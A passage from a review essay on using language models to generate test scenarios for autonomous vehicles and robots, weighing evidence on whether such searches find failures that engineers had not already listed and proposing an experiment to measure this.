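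This is weaker evidence about undescribed failures. A fixed rule assigned each attack to one of six types according to the other car's position and direction, so even an unusual attack would have received one of those labels. The search also didn't start from a written description, so it can't show how far a search that did would move from its description.

μMOEA's results bear more directly on that question, because it found all ten types of violation whether its first generation came from GPT-4 or was random. The opening scenarios therefore had no lasting effect on the number of types, although both versions also received new scenarios from GPT-4 during the search. But each version ran for a full day, and a search with 50 tests has much less opportunity to leave the region where it started.

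### What test results can add

Rollouts provide information that no text contains about a particular controller. In experiments by Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, tests on a robot arm revealed a type of failure missing from the initial list. A language model can also use test results to write better scenarios, but these aren't necessarily less conventional.

Hodge and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model wrote the layouts and another criticised them. After each round of simulations, the system either varied the layouts that had caused trouble or requested new ones. The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random layouts, running each layout 50 times.

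In the two random sets, the robot completed its task in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs. It succeeded less often and hit more obstacles with the language model's layouts, but those layouts covered less of the space. The model tended to place obstacles in the eight main compass directions and often arranged them in circles, lines, arcs or diamonds. One of the random sets also contained a very severe case that the search had found by chance.

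The comparison favours the language model in two ways. The model's layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts often had fewer. A fairer baseline would have placed the maximum number of each at random. The robot had also trained on 15 million randomly generated layouts, so the random tests were much closer to its training than the model's patterns were.

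Hodge and colleagues classify every layout that caused a safety violation as an unknown unsafe scenario, without checking it against a list of known hazards. The two layouts with the worst results both had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which an engineer could easily have suggested. In another layout, the robot completed all 50 runs without a collision or a timeout, although the layout sounded difficult because obstacles blocked the most direct routes.

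The robot's behaviour was less obvious than the layouts. When obstacles boxed it in, it either kept trying to escape until time ran out or pushed one aside. Engineers can therefore find a response that nobody had described in a familiar scenario, but only if they record what the robot did as well as whether it failed.

### Variety and realism in existing studies

Most diversity measures can't show whether a failure is new to people. Song and colleagues found more than 160 evaluation measures in the studies they surveyed, and significantly more studies measured realism than diversity. The diversity measures include the number of distinct failures, the distance between vehicle paths and the share of a neural network that the tests activate. None of these compares failures with a list of hazards that people have already described. Ghazal and colleagues use a diversity measure that compares each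 scenario only with earlier ones from the same run. A search can score well on such measures by finding many different failures that engineers already know about.

Common measures of realism may even hinder the search for new failures, because they favor scenes that resemble recorded traffic. A filter based on similarity may remove rare scenes along with impossible ones. Removing the filter isn't a good solution, though. Song and colleagues describe an image generator that, when asked for increasingly unusual driving conditions, put tornadoes on top of cars and sent extraterrestrial creatures across the road. Checking whether a scene is physically possible would be safer than requiring it to resemble past data.

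The scenarios are also fairly narrow. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most generators concentrate on structured city streets or highways and on medium difficulty, and few cover bad weather, rural roads or complex interactions between several road users. But Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* that older methods based on rules, expert knowledge or recorded data often produce limited variety too. Language models could therefore widen the range of tests without reaching every undescribed failure.

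How engineers ask for proposals may also matter. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models. In 80.5% of the answers, the model compared time to a river. Of the 37 other comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. Changing the prompt also made the answers more diverse.

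The study was about metaphors rather than hazards, and it has no human answers to the same question, so we can't tell whether people would have given more varied ones. Still, the result suggests that asking once for 30 different hazards may give more variety than asking 30 times for the most likely one. Engineers can check this before running any tests.

### Model-written hazards against human lists

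Some studies directly compare language models with safety engineers. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reports that a language-model process identified, on average, 20% more hazards than engineers did. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite this result for an automatic emergency braking system.

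If engineers list 50 hazards and a language model lists 60, anywhere from 10 to 60 of the model's hazards could be missing from the engineers' list. The totals alone don't show how much the lists overlap. Engineers would also have to run tests to find out which of the missing hazards make the system fail.

Two lists can describe the same hazard in different words, which makes them hard to compare. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared safety analyses by different language models. Its first method matched items by identifier and reported 100% disagreement even when the names were synonyms. Matching by meaning gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than a later method that looked for shared words. A study that relied on wording would therefore greatly overestimate how many hazards were new.

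*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a method for judging whether tests of AI agents that use software tools are novel. The method classifies every existing test by mechanism, position and scenario. A new test counts as novel if no existing test has the same mechanism and position. If one does, a language model judges whether the scenario is different. Engineers could classify robot tests in a similar way, but they would need a fixed vocabulary for the labels because the first step requires an exact match.

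*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed definition of coverage. It also suggests having language models write fictional failure reports where no real ones exist, an approach it describes as unexplored. No published study appears to have measured how many of the failures found by a language-model-guided search were missing from a list people had written beforehand.

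### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could start by asking engineers to list hazards for one robot or vehicle before anyone runs a test. Each engineer should work alone and see the same system description as the language model, but none of the model's proposals. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that people who start by reading an AI's analysis look for fewer hazards outside it, and estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the AI found. That range was not measured, but having engineers write their lists first is an easy precaution.

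The lists need numerical ranges, because otherwise judges would have to decide after the tests what an engineer had meant by a phrase like "close cut-in". The fault at 10 m counts as described if the engineer defined that phrase as a gap of 5 m to 15 m, but not if the range was 2 m to 6 m. Researchers should also add existing crash categories and reports, since a hazard can be well documented even if none of these engineers thinks of it.

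Asking only a few engineers would also make ordinary hazards look undescribed. If one engineer in ten would list a particular hazard, there is a 59% chance that five engineers would all miss it, and a 12% chance that 20 would.

Researchers would then run several searches on the same controller, with the same scenario space, surrogate and number of tests:

- an unguided search that starts from evenly spread scenarios
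- a search that starts from the language model's proposals and keeps using them as weights
- the same guided search with half its tests reserved for unguided choices
- a search that uses the engineers' lists in place of the language model's proposals

The last search would show whether the model adds anything the engineers couldn't have supplied themselves. The shared space should include every setting that the engineers or the model suggested, so that all the searches can reach the same failures.

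After the tests, researchers would pool the failures and group those with the same cause, so that variations of one fault don't count as separate discoveries. Judges who don't know which search found each failure would then check whether it falls within any of the listed ranges.

Researchers should compare both the share and the number of undescribed failures. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, 1,000 uniform draws would find on average about 9.5 different described failures and 3.2 undescribed ones, so 25% of the failures found would be undescribed. A search with half its draws guided would find about 14.9 and 2.0, so 12% would be undescribed. The guided search's share is less than half as large, but it finds more failures in total and only about one fewer undescribed failure.

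These numbers are small, so researchers would have to repeat each search many times. Pooling also leaves out any failure that every search misses. If the simulator is fast enough, researchers could run a full grid afterwards to count those failures.
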